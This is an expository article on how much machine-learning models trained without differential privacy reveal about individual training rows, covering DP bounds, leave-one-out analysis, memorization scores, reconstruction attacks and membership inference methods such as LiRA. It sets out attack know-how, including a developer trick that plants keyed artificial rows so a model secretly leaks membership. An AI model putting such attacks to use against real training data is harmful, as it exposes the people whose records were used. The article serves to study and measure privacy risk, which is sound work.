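# How Much a Trained Model Reveals About Individual Training Rows When It Was Not Built With Differential Privacy

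## Training rows, trained models and what differential privacy would guarantee

Much of the data used to train machine-learning models describes people, including their hospital records, purchases, photographs and messages. Once a model is in use, outsiders can query it and sometimes download it. Privacy researchers study how much those outsiders can learn about a single row, or entry, in the training data. They mostly study two attacks. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model to decide whether a given row was in its training data. In attribute inference, an attacker who knows the other values in a row uses a model to guess a missing one. Differential privacy (DP), which dates from 2006, is a mathematical property of a training procedure that limits what any attack can gain from a single row. Ordinary training methods lack this property, so their models come with no such limit.

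### From rows to parameters

A training row, or record, is one training example, such as one patient's entry in a table, one image or one text. The word "row" comes from databases. Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, models a database as a collection of rows, each holding a different individual's data. In training sets, one person's data is often spread over many rows. One person may have written hundreds of the texts in a corpus, and a limit on what the model reveals about one row then covers only a small part of what that person contributed. For this reason, Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, separate example-level privacy, which protects one row, from user-level privacy, which protects everything that comes from one person.

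Training turns rows into parameters, the numbers that fix how the model responds to an input. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent. It starts from some initial parameters θ₀ and takes a row. It computes the loss, a measure of how badly the current parameters predict that row, and then the gradient g, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It moves the parameters a small step η the other way and goes on to the next row. After n steps the result is

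θₙ = θ₀ − η (g₀ + g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁).

Each row therefore has its own term in the sum. It also affects every later gradient indirectly, because it has shifted the parameters at which those gradients are computed. Real training runs average over batches of rows and pass through the data several times, but the model still depends on each row. Anything a model reveals about a row because that row was used must come from the leave-one-out change, the difference between the models trained with and without it.

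### Black-box and white-box access

Someone with black-box access sees only the model's answers to inputs they choose. Depending on the product, an answer may be a label, a list of probabilities or a passage of text, and a list of probabilities carries more detail than a label. Someone with white-box access has the model's parameters, as does anyone who downloads a model with open weights. A white-box attacker can run the model privately and reproduce every black-box answer, so they have at least as much information as a black-box attacker.

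*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that two training results may lie far apart in parameter space yet give almost identical predictions. A row could therefore shift the parameters noticeably while barely changing the answers, in which case the parameters could reveal more about it. Still, restricting outsiders to the answers does not guarantee safety. Pillutla and colleagues note that researchers have extracted exact copies of training data from production language models using only black-box access.

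### Measuring an attack

Most membership attacks give each row a score, where a high score means "probably a member", and label every row at or above some threshold a member. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker labels members, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker labels members. The table below gives invented scores for five members and five non-members. The last two columns of each row give the TPR and FPR when the threshold is set at that row's score.

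| Row | Score | In the training data? | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| B | 0.81 | yes | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0.78 | no | 40% | 20% |
| D | 0.62 | yes | 60% | 20% |
| E | 0.60 | no | 60% | 40% |
| F | 0.55 | yes | 80% | 40% |
| G | 0.52 | no | 80% | 60% |
| H | 0.45 | no | 80% | 80% |
| I | 0.40 | yes | 100% | 80% |
| J | 0.30 | no | 100% | 100% |

Plotting TPR against FPR as the threshold falls gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Here the member has the higher score in 18 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.72. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack would give 1.0.

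An attacker who labels only rows A and B as members catches 40% of the members with no false positives, even though an AUC of 0.72 looks mediocre. That is why *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy* (2023) describes the attacker's aim as the highest possible TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.001. Estimating the TPR at such a low FPR takes thousands of non-members, so ten rows are too few.

### The definition

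Write M for a randomised training procedure and M(D) for the model it produces from the dataset D. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one row and for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come from the procedure's own random choices. S can be any collection of results, for example all models that give a certain patient's diagnosis a probability above 90%. Adding or removing one row can multiply the probability that the result falls in S by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. This factor is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1, 2.72 for ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 for ε = 8. Some papers define D′ by replacing a row instead of adding or removing one. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so values of ε from the two conventions are not directly comparable.

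The allowance δ has to be very small. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2014) observe in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy* that a procedure that picks one of the n rows at random and publishes it in full satisfies the inequality with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n, although it always exposes somebody. They show that the guarantee remains meaningful when δ is below roughly ε²/n, which is one in a million for 10,000 rows and ε = 0.1.

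Training can meet the definition at a price. The usual method, DP-SGD, changes stochastic gradient descent in two places: it shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed length, so that no row can push the parameters too far in one step, and it adds random noise to every step. Ordinary training does neither. It does involve chance, in the initial parameters and in the order of the rows, but chance alone is not enough, since somebody has to prove the inequality for every pair of datasets. A procedure with no randomness at all cannot satisfy it, as *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, notes. If removing a row changes a deterministic result, the probability of the old result drops from 1 to 0. (The exception is a procedure that ignores its data.)

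### What the inequality implies for an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether one particular row was in the training data. Whatever the method, it sorts possible models into those that make the attacker answer "member" and those that do not. Let S be the first group. If the row was in the data, the probability that the model falls in S is the true positive rate. If the row was absent, it is the false positive rate. The definition then becomes

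TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

*That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) states the limit in this form. Swapping the two datasets gives a second limit, on how rarely an attacker can miss a member. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proved that differential privacy holds exactly when both limits hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every way of deciding between them. The table shows the highest TPR the two limits allow when δ is 0.00001.

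| ε | Highest TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | Highest TPR at an FPR of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who tolerates one false alarm per thousand non-members can recognise fewer than three in every thousand members. At ε = 8, the guarantee puts almost no limit on how many members the attacker can recognise.

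The same limits cap the AUC. With δ = 0, the cap is e^ε / (1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 for ε = 0.1 and 0.73 for ε = 1. If the invented scores above were exact long-run rates, their AUC of 0.72 would be just under the cap for ε = 1, but their TPR of 40% at an FPR of zero would be impossible at any ε unless δ were at least 0.4. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it can be compatible with a strong guarantee that the TPR at a low FPR rules out.

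If the limit holds for the model's parameters, it also holds for anything later computed from them, including modified versions of the model and the answers it gives. A DP guarantee for white-box access therefore covers black-box access too.

### A guarantee about the procedure, in the worst case

Inspecting a finished model cannot show whether it is differentially private, because differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produced the model. Nissim, Steinke and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers, illustrate this with a school that publishes a "representative" grade average of 3.5. The same figure could be the grade of the alphabetically first student, which it would reveal completely, or an average over the whole class, which would reveal much less about any one student.

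The guarantee is also worst-case in two senses, which Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference Attacks?* It holds even against an attacker who already has every other row, and it holds for all datasets, including contrived ones that nobody would collect. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, therefore describe the risk it measures as a property of the algorithm, independent of the data.

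ε is an upper bound on leakage, and real leakage may be far lower. Erlingsson and colleagues used DP-SGD to train logistic regression models, a simple kind of classifier, on a benchmark called Purchase-100. A model with a proven ε of 10 reached 71% of the accuracy of ordinary training. At an FPR of 5%, its guarantee allowed for an attack that could identify more than 99.99% of members, while the attack they ran identified 7.8%. They concede that their attack was simple, so the true figure could be higher. The bound also depends on the method used to prove it, since three methods of analysis gave an ε of 125, 12.3 and 1 for the same noise level.

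A model trained without DP therefore has no established limit on how much it reveals about its training rows, which may or may not be exposed. *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, by Dwork, Smith and colleagues, gives an example of each case in one setting, where a data holder publishes the average of each of many yes-or-no attributes over a group of n people. The attacker has the target's attributes and those of one unrelated person from the same population, and checks which of the two more closely resembles the published averages. With enough attributes, on the order of n² times a logarithmic factor, this comparison identifies a member of the group with high confidence, even when the averages are considerably distorted.

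Now suppose that each attribute's frequency in the population is one of two well-separated values, and the data holder publishes whichever value is on the same side of the midpoint as the group's average. For nearly every group, changing one row leaves the published values unchanged, and no attacker can tell who was in the group. This second procedure is not differentially private either, because the definition must hold for every possible dataset, and in some datasets the average is so close to the midpoint that changing one row changes the published value.

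### Learning that smoking causes cancer

Differential privacy deliberately allows discoveries about people that do not depend on whether any one person's data is included. In an example Dwork uses, a study finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, and her insurer raises her premium after hearing of the study. Her premium would have risen by the same amount if she had not taken part, so the harm came from the finding rather than from her row. The finding may also help her, if she joins a programme to stop smoking. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2013) take the view that the study did not "leak" the smoker's information, because the effect on the smoker is the same with or without that person in the data.

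Kasiviswanathan and Smith explain that no useful study can offer the stronger guarantee that an observer will believe the same things about Mary afterwards as before. For example, an insurer that did not know smoking was dangerous will change its mind about every smoker when a study shows that it is. They therefore compare what the observer concludes from the actual result with what the same observer would have concluded if Mary's row had been left out. For an ε-differentially private procedure, the probabilities that the observer assigns in the two cases differ by at most e^ε − 1, or about 0.105 when ε = 0.1, whatever the observer believed or knew beforehand.

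Nissim and colleagues illustrate the guarantee of differential privacy with the example of Gertrude, a 65-year-old with a $100,000 life insurance policy. A medical study that does not include her would lead her insurer to put her chance of dying within a year at 2% and charge her $2,000. If she takes part, her own test results suggest a 50% chance, and an insurer that saw them might charge her more than $50,000. If the researchers release only a differentially private summary with ε = 0.01, her participation can raise the insurer's estimate to at most 2.02% and her premium by at most $20. The protection is weaker at ε = 1, where they calculate that a belief held at 50% without her data could reach 73% with it.

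The same distinction applies to every claim that a model has revealed something about a person. A model trained on hospital records may let an outsider guess that a particular smoker has a lung disease, but imputation, which fills in a missing value from general patterns, works equally well for smokers who were never in the records. To show that a patient's row leaked, an attacker has to do better with the model trained on that row than with the model trained without it.

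## The leave-one-out change: what one row does to a model

Let D be a dataset, z one of its rows, D∖z the dataset without that row, and θ(D) the parameters that training on D produces. For an outsider who holds the parameters, the leave-one-out change is θ(D) − θ(D∖z). For an outsider with black-box access, it is the difference between the answers that the models trained on D and D∖z give to an input q, called a query.

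These definitions don't account for chance in training, which usually makes runs on the same data produce different models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of models determined by the dataset. Removing z changes that distribution, and with it the distribution of answers to a query. The leave-one-out change is then a difference between two distributions, and it may show up in the average answer, the spread of the answers, or both.

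### A regression with four rows

Linear regression is simple enough to work out the change by hand. Fit a line through the origin, y = θx, to four rows with x = 1, 1, 1 and 5. Least squares gives the slope θ = Σxy / Σx², and here Σx² = 28. A row's leverage measures how strongly its input values let it pull the fitted model towards itself. In this model it is the row's share of Σx², so it is 25/28 for the last row and 1/28 for each of the others. Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, use a classical identity that connects leverage to the leave-one-out change:

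error with the row = (1 − leverage) × error without the row.

Suppose the first three rows all have y = 2. Without the last row, the slope is 2, so the model predicts 10 at x = 5. If the true value there is 20, the error is 10. Adding the last row to the training data raises the slope to 106/28, or about 3.79, and reduces the error to 10 × 3/28, or about 1.07. A row with x = 1 has the same error of 10 when it is left out if its y is 12 and the other three rows lie exactly on the line with slope 2. Including that row raises the slope only to about 2.36, and the error is still about 9.64.

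The change in the slope has its own formula,

θ(D) − θ(D∖z) = x · e / Σx²,

where e is the error on the row before its inclusion and the sum includes the row. This gives 50/28, or 1.79, for the last row and 10/28, or 0.36, for the other one. If e is zero the slope does not move at all, however high the leverage.

Wang (2017), in *Per-instance Differential Privacy*, proves a general version for models that minimise a smooth total loss:

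θ(D) − θ(D∖z) = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ(D∖z), z).

Here ∇ℓ(θ(D∖z), z) is the gradient of the loss on the row, evaluated at the model trained without that row. H is a matrix that measures the curvature of the total loss, averaged along the straight line between the two models. In the four-row example, with half the squared error as the loss, H is 28 and the gradient is −x · e.

The formula is exact, but using it requires both models. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, avoid retraining by evaluating the gradient and the curvature at θ(D), the model already trained. In the four-row example, this approximation is accurate for ordinary rows but badly understates the effect of the last row, which affects the slope most. For that row, it uses the error of 1.07 that remains after training instead of the original 10, so it estimates the change in slope as 0.19 when the true change is 1.79. For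 a row with x = 1, it gives 0.34, close to the true 0.36.

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training finds it, which is unrealistic for neural networks. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that weaker conditions suffice. If the training steps shrink at a suitable rate and the run settles in a local minimum, then under some further assumptions the influence function gives the sensitivity of the final parameters to a row's weight, except along directions in which the loss is flat. This result applies to slight reductions in a row's weight, and removing the row is a larger change.

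### Self-influence, memorization and distinguishability

One measure of the leave-one-out change is self-influence, the change in the loss on a row when that row is included in training. With squared error, inclusion cuts the loss from 100 to about 1.1 for the last of the four rows, but only to about 93 for the row with x = 1. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) reports an averaged version for networks that add up the digits shown in an image. The researchers trained 100 models, each on a random 80% of 40,000 examples. For each example containing a 9, a rare digit in that dataset, they compared the loss between models trained with the example and models trained without it. Inclusion lowered the loss by 2.41 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.54 and a largest reduction of 80.38.

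For classifiers, the usual measure is the memorization score. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it for a row with input x and recorded label y as

mem(z) = Pr[h(x) = y, with h trained on D] − Pr[h(x) = y, with h trained on D∖z],

where h is the trained model and the probabilities come from the randomness of training. If a model gives a patient's recorded diagnosis in 95% of runs that include the patient's row and in 20% of runs that leave it out, the score is 0.75. This is self-influence with accuracy in place of loss.

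Because the memorization score counts only correct labels, it can miss a change that an attacker would notice. For example, a model might always label a row correctly, but assign that label a probability of 0.99 when the row was in the training data and 0.70 when it was not. The row's memorization score would be zero, but anyone who saw the probabilities could tell whether the model was trained on it.

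Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, propose a more general measure. Leave-one-out distinguishability (LOOD) is a statistical distance between the answers to a query q from models trained with the row and the answers from models trained without it:

LOOD(q) = dist(answers to q after training on D, answers to q after training on D∖z).

LOOD mainly uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as its distance. This is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two distributions give to an answer, averaged over answers drawn from one of them. If the distance is instead the difference between the two distributions' means, LOOD reduces to influence. If the query is also the row itself and the answer is scored as right or wrong, LOOD reduces to the memorization score.

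The choice of distance affects which rows appear most influential. In a one-dimensional regression that Mlodozeniec and colleagues constructed, removing one row shifted the average prediction most, while removing a different row changed the distribution of predictions most. Removing the second row moved the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run. Ye and colleagues found the same discrepancy when they compared both distances with the success of membership inference. For some rows, especially artificial images made of random pixels, the change in the average was small but the attack AUC was high. The KL divergence tracked the AUC consistently.

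### One row in one dataset, or the worst case over all of them

All these measures concern a particular row in a particular dataset, while differential privacy must hold for every row and every dataset. Wang's per-instance differential privacy connects the two by applying the same inequality, in both directions, to one fixed dataset and one fixed row. Each pair of dataset and row has its own ε, and the largest ε over all possible pairs is the ε of ordinary DP. A procedure with a worst-case ε of 10 could therefore have an ε of 0.1 for a given person in a given dataset.

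Suppose someone adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to the slope of the four-row regression and releases the result. The per-instance ε is then proportional to the change in the slope, so if the last row and a row with x = 1 both have an error of 10, ε is five times as large for the last row. Ordinary DP would have to cover rows with any values of x and y, including rows that move the slope arbitrarily far, so no finite ε is possible unless those values are limited.

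Wang compared per-instance DP with ordinary DP in a simulated regression with bounded values and noise added to the coefficients. For the people in the dataset, the per-instance losses were less than a tenth of the procedure's ε under ordinary DP. Even the worst row that anyone could have added to that dataset had a per-instance ε about a sixth of the ordinary one.

It is debatable whether people outside the dataset need the same protection. In Wang's example, a census bureau publishes a township's average household income with some noise. The richest person on earth might earn more than the township's entire economic output, so the published figure would reveal with near certainty that this person does not live there. Ordinary DP counts that as a privacy loss, although the person would probably not object.

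Per-instance DP is a tool for analysis and cannot replace the ordinary guarantee. A row's ε depends on the whole dataset, so publishing it, or even telling it to the person concerned, can reveal private information. A data holder also cannot choose the noise to suit each dataset, because that creates a different procedure with different leave-one-out changes.

### When training involves no chance

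If a procedure uses no randomness, the per-instance ε is infinite for any row that changes the result at all. For example, suppose a company with five employees announces that their average salary is exactly 52,000, and an attacker knows four of the salaries: 40,000, 45,000, 50,000 and 55,000. The five salaries add up to 260,000 and the known four to 190,000, so the attacker can work out that the fifth is 70,000.

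Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, extend this to trained models. Their attacker has the model's parameters and knows the training procedure and every row except one. If training is deterministic, the attacker can trivially decide membership by training a model with each candidate for the missing row and checking which one matches the released model.

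For many linear models, an attacker who knows all the other rows can compute the missing one without a list of candidates. In ordinary linear regression with an intercept, the errors of all the rows sum to zero at the least-squares solution, so the missing row's error is minus the sum of the known errors. Each input column, multiplied by the errors, also sums to zero, which gives one equation for each unknown input value. Solving these equations requires dividing by the missing row's error, so the method fails only if that error is exactly zero. Adding the error to the model's prediction for the recovered inputs gives the label. Balle and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic and ridge regression, and point out that it holds whether or not the model overfits. The missing row can therefore be recovered even from a model that predicts new cases as well as the ones it was trained on.

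The four-row regression has no intercept, so its slope gives only one equation. That is not enough to find both x and y for the missing row, but an attacker who knows that x = 5 can solve for y.

### What the attacker does not know

Real attackers rarely have all of this information. They may not know the random seed, which fixes the initial parameters and the order of the rows. Balle and colleagues tested how much this matters for image classifiers. They trained thousands of models on the known images plus a different extra image each time, then trained a second network to work out the extra image from a model's parameters. They counted an attack as successful if its average squared pixel error was lower than that of the closest image the attacker already had, which was 0.0232 for the handwritten digits of MNIST and 0.0291 for the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The attack's errors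 were 0.0089 on MNIST and 0.0049 on CIFAR-10 when the attacker knew the initial parameters, but they rose to 0.0695 and 0.0931 when the attacker did not, so the attack failed.

Not knowing the order of the rows offered no such protection. The initial parameters may also be public, as when a developer further trains a published model on private data. The result concerns reconstructing a whole image, which is much harder than deciding whether a given image was in the training data.

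Attackers also rarely know the other rows. Someone who sees a slope of 3.79 and knows that the first three rows all have y = 2 can be sure that a fourth row raised the slope from 2. Someone who doesn't know those rows can't rule out that they produced the slope on their own.

*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes two experiments for measuring leakage as games between an attacker and a challenger. In both, the challenger trains a model with or without a fixed row, and the attacker has to say which. If the other rows are also fixed, models trained with the row differ from one another only through the seed, as do models trained without it, and the attacker's success measures what the procedure leaks about that row in that dataset. If the challenger draws the other rows afresh each time, the models also vary because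 of those rows, and the result is an average over the datasets the row might appear in. The other rows can matter a great deal. A row with x = 5 has a leverage of 25/28 beside three rows with x = 1, but only 1/4 beside three others with x = 5.

The same paper shows how much knowing the other rows helps an attacker. On Purchase-100, with a false positive rate of about 5%, an idealised attack using models trained on exactly the remaining rows recognised 82% of 500 members. An attack using models trained on fresh samples from the same population recognised 20%.

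The measures introduced so far differ in what they hold fixed:

| Measure | The row | The other rows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DP | worst case | worst case |
| Per-instance DP | fixed | fixed |
| Memorization score and LOOD, as defined | fixed | fixed |
| Memorization score, as usually estimated | fixed | drawn at random |

Estimating the memorization score directly requires retraining many times without each row, which Feldman and Zhang put at millions of training runs for 50,000 rows. Instead, they trained 2,000 to 4,000 models, each on a random 70% of the data. Every row was in some of these training sets and missing from others, so they could use the same models to estimate every row's score. The resulting score is an average over many smaller datasets and may differ from the score for the full dataset.

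The effect of a single row is hard to see even when the other rows are fixed. Removing one row from a large dataset barely changes the distribution of models, so it takes many training runs to tell apart the distributions with and without that row. Earlier work criticized influence functions for failing to predict the outcome of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues attribute much of this failure to noise, since no method can predict which model a random run will produce. *MAGIC* (2025) removes that noise by holding the training randomness fixed and predicting how one specific model would have turned out on different data. For the language model Gemma-2B, the predicted test losses after dropping random 1% subsets of the fine-tuning data had a correlation of 0.97 with the actual losses. However, dropping 1% of the data is a much larger change than dropping one row.

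### Calculating the change without retraining

In their work on leave-one-out distinguishability, Ye and colleagues avoid retraining by replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a model for which the distribution of predictions has an exact formula. A Gaussian process treats the outputs at any set of inputs as jointly normal, and a function called the kernel, K, specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs vary together. After training on D, the prediction at a query q is normal, with

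mean = K_qD (K_DD + σ²I)⁻¹ y_D and variance = K_qq − K_qD (K_DD + σ²I)⁻¹ K_Dq.

The subscripts show which inputs the kernel compares, y_D holds the training labels, σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and I is the identity matrix. Calculate the mean μ₁ and variance v₁ with the row in D, and μ₀ and v₀ without it. The KL divergence is then

½ [v₀/v₁ − 1 − ln(v₀/v₁) + (μ₀ − μ₁)²/v₁].

Suppose that a row resembles no other, that K = 1 when an input is compared with itself, and that σ² = 0.01. Including the row reduces the variance of the prediction at that row from 1 to about 0.01. If the row's label equals the mean predicted without the row, the mean does not move and a measure based on averages would show no change, but the divergence is still about 48.

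The method can be applied to neural networks because the outputs of a randomly initialised network approach a Gaussian process as its layers become wider. The match is looser after training, so Ye and colleagues checked the method against networks retrained with and without selected rows. Attack success on the Gaussian processes correlated strongly with attack success on the networks. The calculated change in the mean also matched the observed change in predictions better than influence functions did. The calculation took 40 GPU minutes, compared with 100 GPU hours for retraining.

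Because the method takes little compute, they could search for the query that reveals most about a row. They prove that, for a broad class of kernels, the row itself is a stationary point of LOOD, meaning that a very small change to the query makes almost no difference to LOOD. A stationary point need not be a maximum, so they also ran a test. For 70 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, they moved the query along a random line through the image, up to 50 units each way. With Gaussian processes the leakage always peaked at the image itself, and with trained networks it peaked close by, at −2.4 units on average with a standard deviation of 6.0. In a separate test with Gaussian processes, sets of up to eight optimised queries never revealed more than the single query on the row. An attacker who already has the row and wants to know whether it was in the training data therefore loses little by querying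 only that row.

An exception occurs when the developer first rescales all the data using averages computed from the training set. Removing one row then slightly alters every other row, and a query somewhat different from the removed row can reveal more. The average prediction also often changes most at a point other than the row itself. In the four-row regression, removing the last row changes the prediction by 8.9 at x = 5 and by 17.9 at x = 10. But if the slope varies at random from run to run, the spread of the predictions doubles as well, so the answers at x = 10 are no easier to tell apart.

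The formulas also allowed Ye and colleagues to study activation functions, the simple non-linear functions that a network applies between its layers. They compared ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with smooth functions such as GeLU. As a network gets deeper, its kernel moves towards a constant, so that all inputs look alike and the predictions retain little about any one row. This happens faster with ReLU, which suggests that smooth functions leak more at the same depth. The proof supplies only an upper limit on the leakage, and a lower limit for ReLU does not by itself show that ReLU leaks less. The experiments do point that way: in ten-layer networks that told cars from planes, membership inference succeeded more often with GeLU than with ReLU across 20 randomly chosen rows. (One sentence in the paper has the two functions the other way round, contrary to its theory, its plotted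 results and its conclusion.)

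## Membership inference: was this row in the training data?

Membership inference is a test between two hypotheses: the developer trained the model with the row, or without it. Each hypothesis corresponds to a distribution of possible models, and the attacker has to decide which distribution the model came from.

### The best possible test

Call the two distributions P_in and P_out. The likelihood ratio of a model θ is

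Λ(θ) = P_in(θ) / P_out(θ),

which is how much more probable that model is if the row was in the training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, start from a classical result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all tests with a given false positive rate, the one with the highest true positive rate answers "member" whenever Λ exceeds some threshold. To see why, think of a test as a list of the models that lead to the answer "member". Each model on the list adds its P_in to the true positive rate and its P_out to the false positive rate. An attacker with a fixed allowance of false positives should therefore list the models with the highest ratios first.

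The leave-one-out change also limits how well any membership test can do. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) defines an attacker's advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. If S is the set of models for which the attacker answers "member", the advantage is P_in(S) − P_out(S). The largest possible advantage, over all sets S, is the total variation distance between the two distributions. If a row barely changes the distribution of models, every membership test can therefore do little better than guessing. An attacker who doesn't know the other rows faces a mixture of many such pairs of distributions, which can only reduce the distance.

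Yeom and colleagues prove that the advantage is at most e^ε − 1 for an ε-differentially private procedure. Advantage cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.69. The limits on true and false positive rates given earlier imply a tighter bound of (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.46 for ε = 1.

Now take two rows, and suppose that an attack turns each model into a single score. For both rows the scores are normally distributed with variance 1, whether or not the row was in the training data. Including the first row raises the mean score by one, and including the second raises it by four. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, give the AUC for normal scores as

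AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The other figures in the table follow from the same distributions.

| | Means one apart | Means four apart |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.998 |
| Largest possible advantage | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| TPR at an FPR of 1% | 9.2% | 95% |
| TPR at an FPR of 0.1% | 1.8% | 82% |

The first row's AUC is well above guessing, but an attacker who accepts one false alarm in a thousand will almost always miss it.

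### From pooled DNA to machine learning

Membership inference began in genetics. Some studies compare the DNA of people who have a disease with the DNA of people who do not, and publish how common each genetic variant is in each group. In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that an attacker can use these frequencies to tell whether someone took part, given that person's DNA and the variant frequencies in a similar reference group. Dwork and colleagues recall that the result surprised geneticists, and that the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust responded by severely restricting access to such statistics.

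One person in a group of n shifts each variant's frequency by only about 1/n, while chance differences between groups are about 1/√n. But the shifts are all towards the target's own DNA, so they add up over many variants, while the chance differences partly cancel. If the attacker knows the population frequencies and the d variants are independent, a simple score that adds up the evidence has means for members and non-members that are about √(d/n) standard deviations apart. For a group of 1,000 people, the means are one standard deviation apart with 1,000 variants, as in the first row of the table, and four apart with 16,000.

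Shokri and colleagues brought membership inference to machine learning in 2017. They trained reference models, called shadow models, on data similar to the target model's. An attacker knows which rows went into each shadow model and can use this to train another network to distinguish a model's outputs on members from its outputs on non-members. Yeom and colleagues later found that a much simpler attack works nearly as well. The attacker queries the model once and labels the row a member if its loss is below the average training loss. In Yeom's comparison, this attack found the same share of members as Shokri's, and the rows it labeled as members were only slightly less likely to be members.

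### The generalisation gap

A loss threshold works because models usually fit their training rows better than new ones. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new rows minus the average loss on training rows. Yeom and colleagues tie it to membership inference with a simple attack. If the loss can never exceed B, the attacker answers "non-member" with probability loss/B and "member" otherwise. The true positive rate is then 1 minus the average training loss over B, and the false positive rate is 1 minus the average loss on new rows over B. Subtracting gives

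advantage = generalisation gap / B.

When the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, B is 1 and the attacker answers "member" whenever the model gets the label right. This attack has an advantage of 0.09 against a model that is 99% accurate on its training data and 90% accurate on new data. It wrongly labels 90% of non-members as members, so a positive answer is very weak evidence that a row was in the training data.

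A large gap therefore guarantees some leakage, but leakage can also occur when the gap is small, because the gap is an average. Measured in accuracy, it is essentially the average memorization score of the training rows. If 100 of 10,000 rows have a score of 1 and the rest have a score of 0, the gap is one percentage point and the simple attack has an advantage of 0.01. Yet for each of those 100 rows, the model predicts the recorded label if and only if it was trained on that row, so an attacker who knows this can tell without error whether each one was in the training data.

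The accuracy gap also doesn't measure how confident the model is. Jebreel and Sánchez (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 that was 99.9% accurate on training images and 93.6% accurate on new ones. Its average loss was 71 times as high on the new images. Stronger measures against overfitting narrowed the accuracy gap only from 6.3 to 4.7 points but cut the loss ratio from 71 to 1.9. At an FPR of 0.1%, the share of members that a strong attack could recognise fell from 10.3% to 2.7%. Carlini and colleagues likewise found one CIFAR-10 model that was 100 times as vulnerable as another with the same accuracy gap.

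A malicious developer can make a model leak membership with little overfitting. Yeom and colleagues describe a training procedure that uses secret keys to generate several artificial rows, both inputs and labels, from each real row and adds them to the training data. Anyone who holds the keys can generate the same inputs for a suspected member and check whether the model returns the matching labels. With three keys, this attack reached an advantage of at least 0.9 on sufficiently large image classifiers, while their accuracy on new images fell by less than five points. On MNIST, the generalisation gap stayed below 0.02.

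### LiRA: a separate test for each row

A single loss threshold treats all rows as equally hard to predict. Carlini and colleagues tried one on a CIFAR-10 model that had been trained on half of the images they tested. Of the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, slightly fewer than guessing would give. Many images have a low loss simply because they are easy to predict. The 1% with the highest loss were all non-members, so the attack was good at identifying non-members. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) notes that early attacks generally used one threshold for all rows, and that calibrating the threshold to each row makes them much stronger.

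Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) estimates Λ separately for each row. The attacker trains many reference models, half with the row and half without. Each model gives the row's recorded label some probability p, which the attacker converts to a score, log(p/(1 − p)). These scores are roughly normally distributed, and the conversion spreads out high probabilities, so 0.99 becomes 4.6 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the row and another to the scores from models trained without it. The estimate of Λ is the ratio of the two densities at the target model's score.

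Suppose the target model gives a row's label a probability of 0.97, which is a score of 3.5. If the score averages 4.6 in reference models trained with the row and 0.85 in those trained without it, and both distributions have variance 1, the likelihood ratio is about 17. For an easier row, where the averages are 4.0 with the row and 3.5 without it, the same score gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is very weak evidence that the row was absent.

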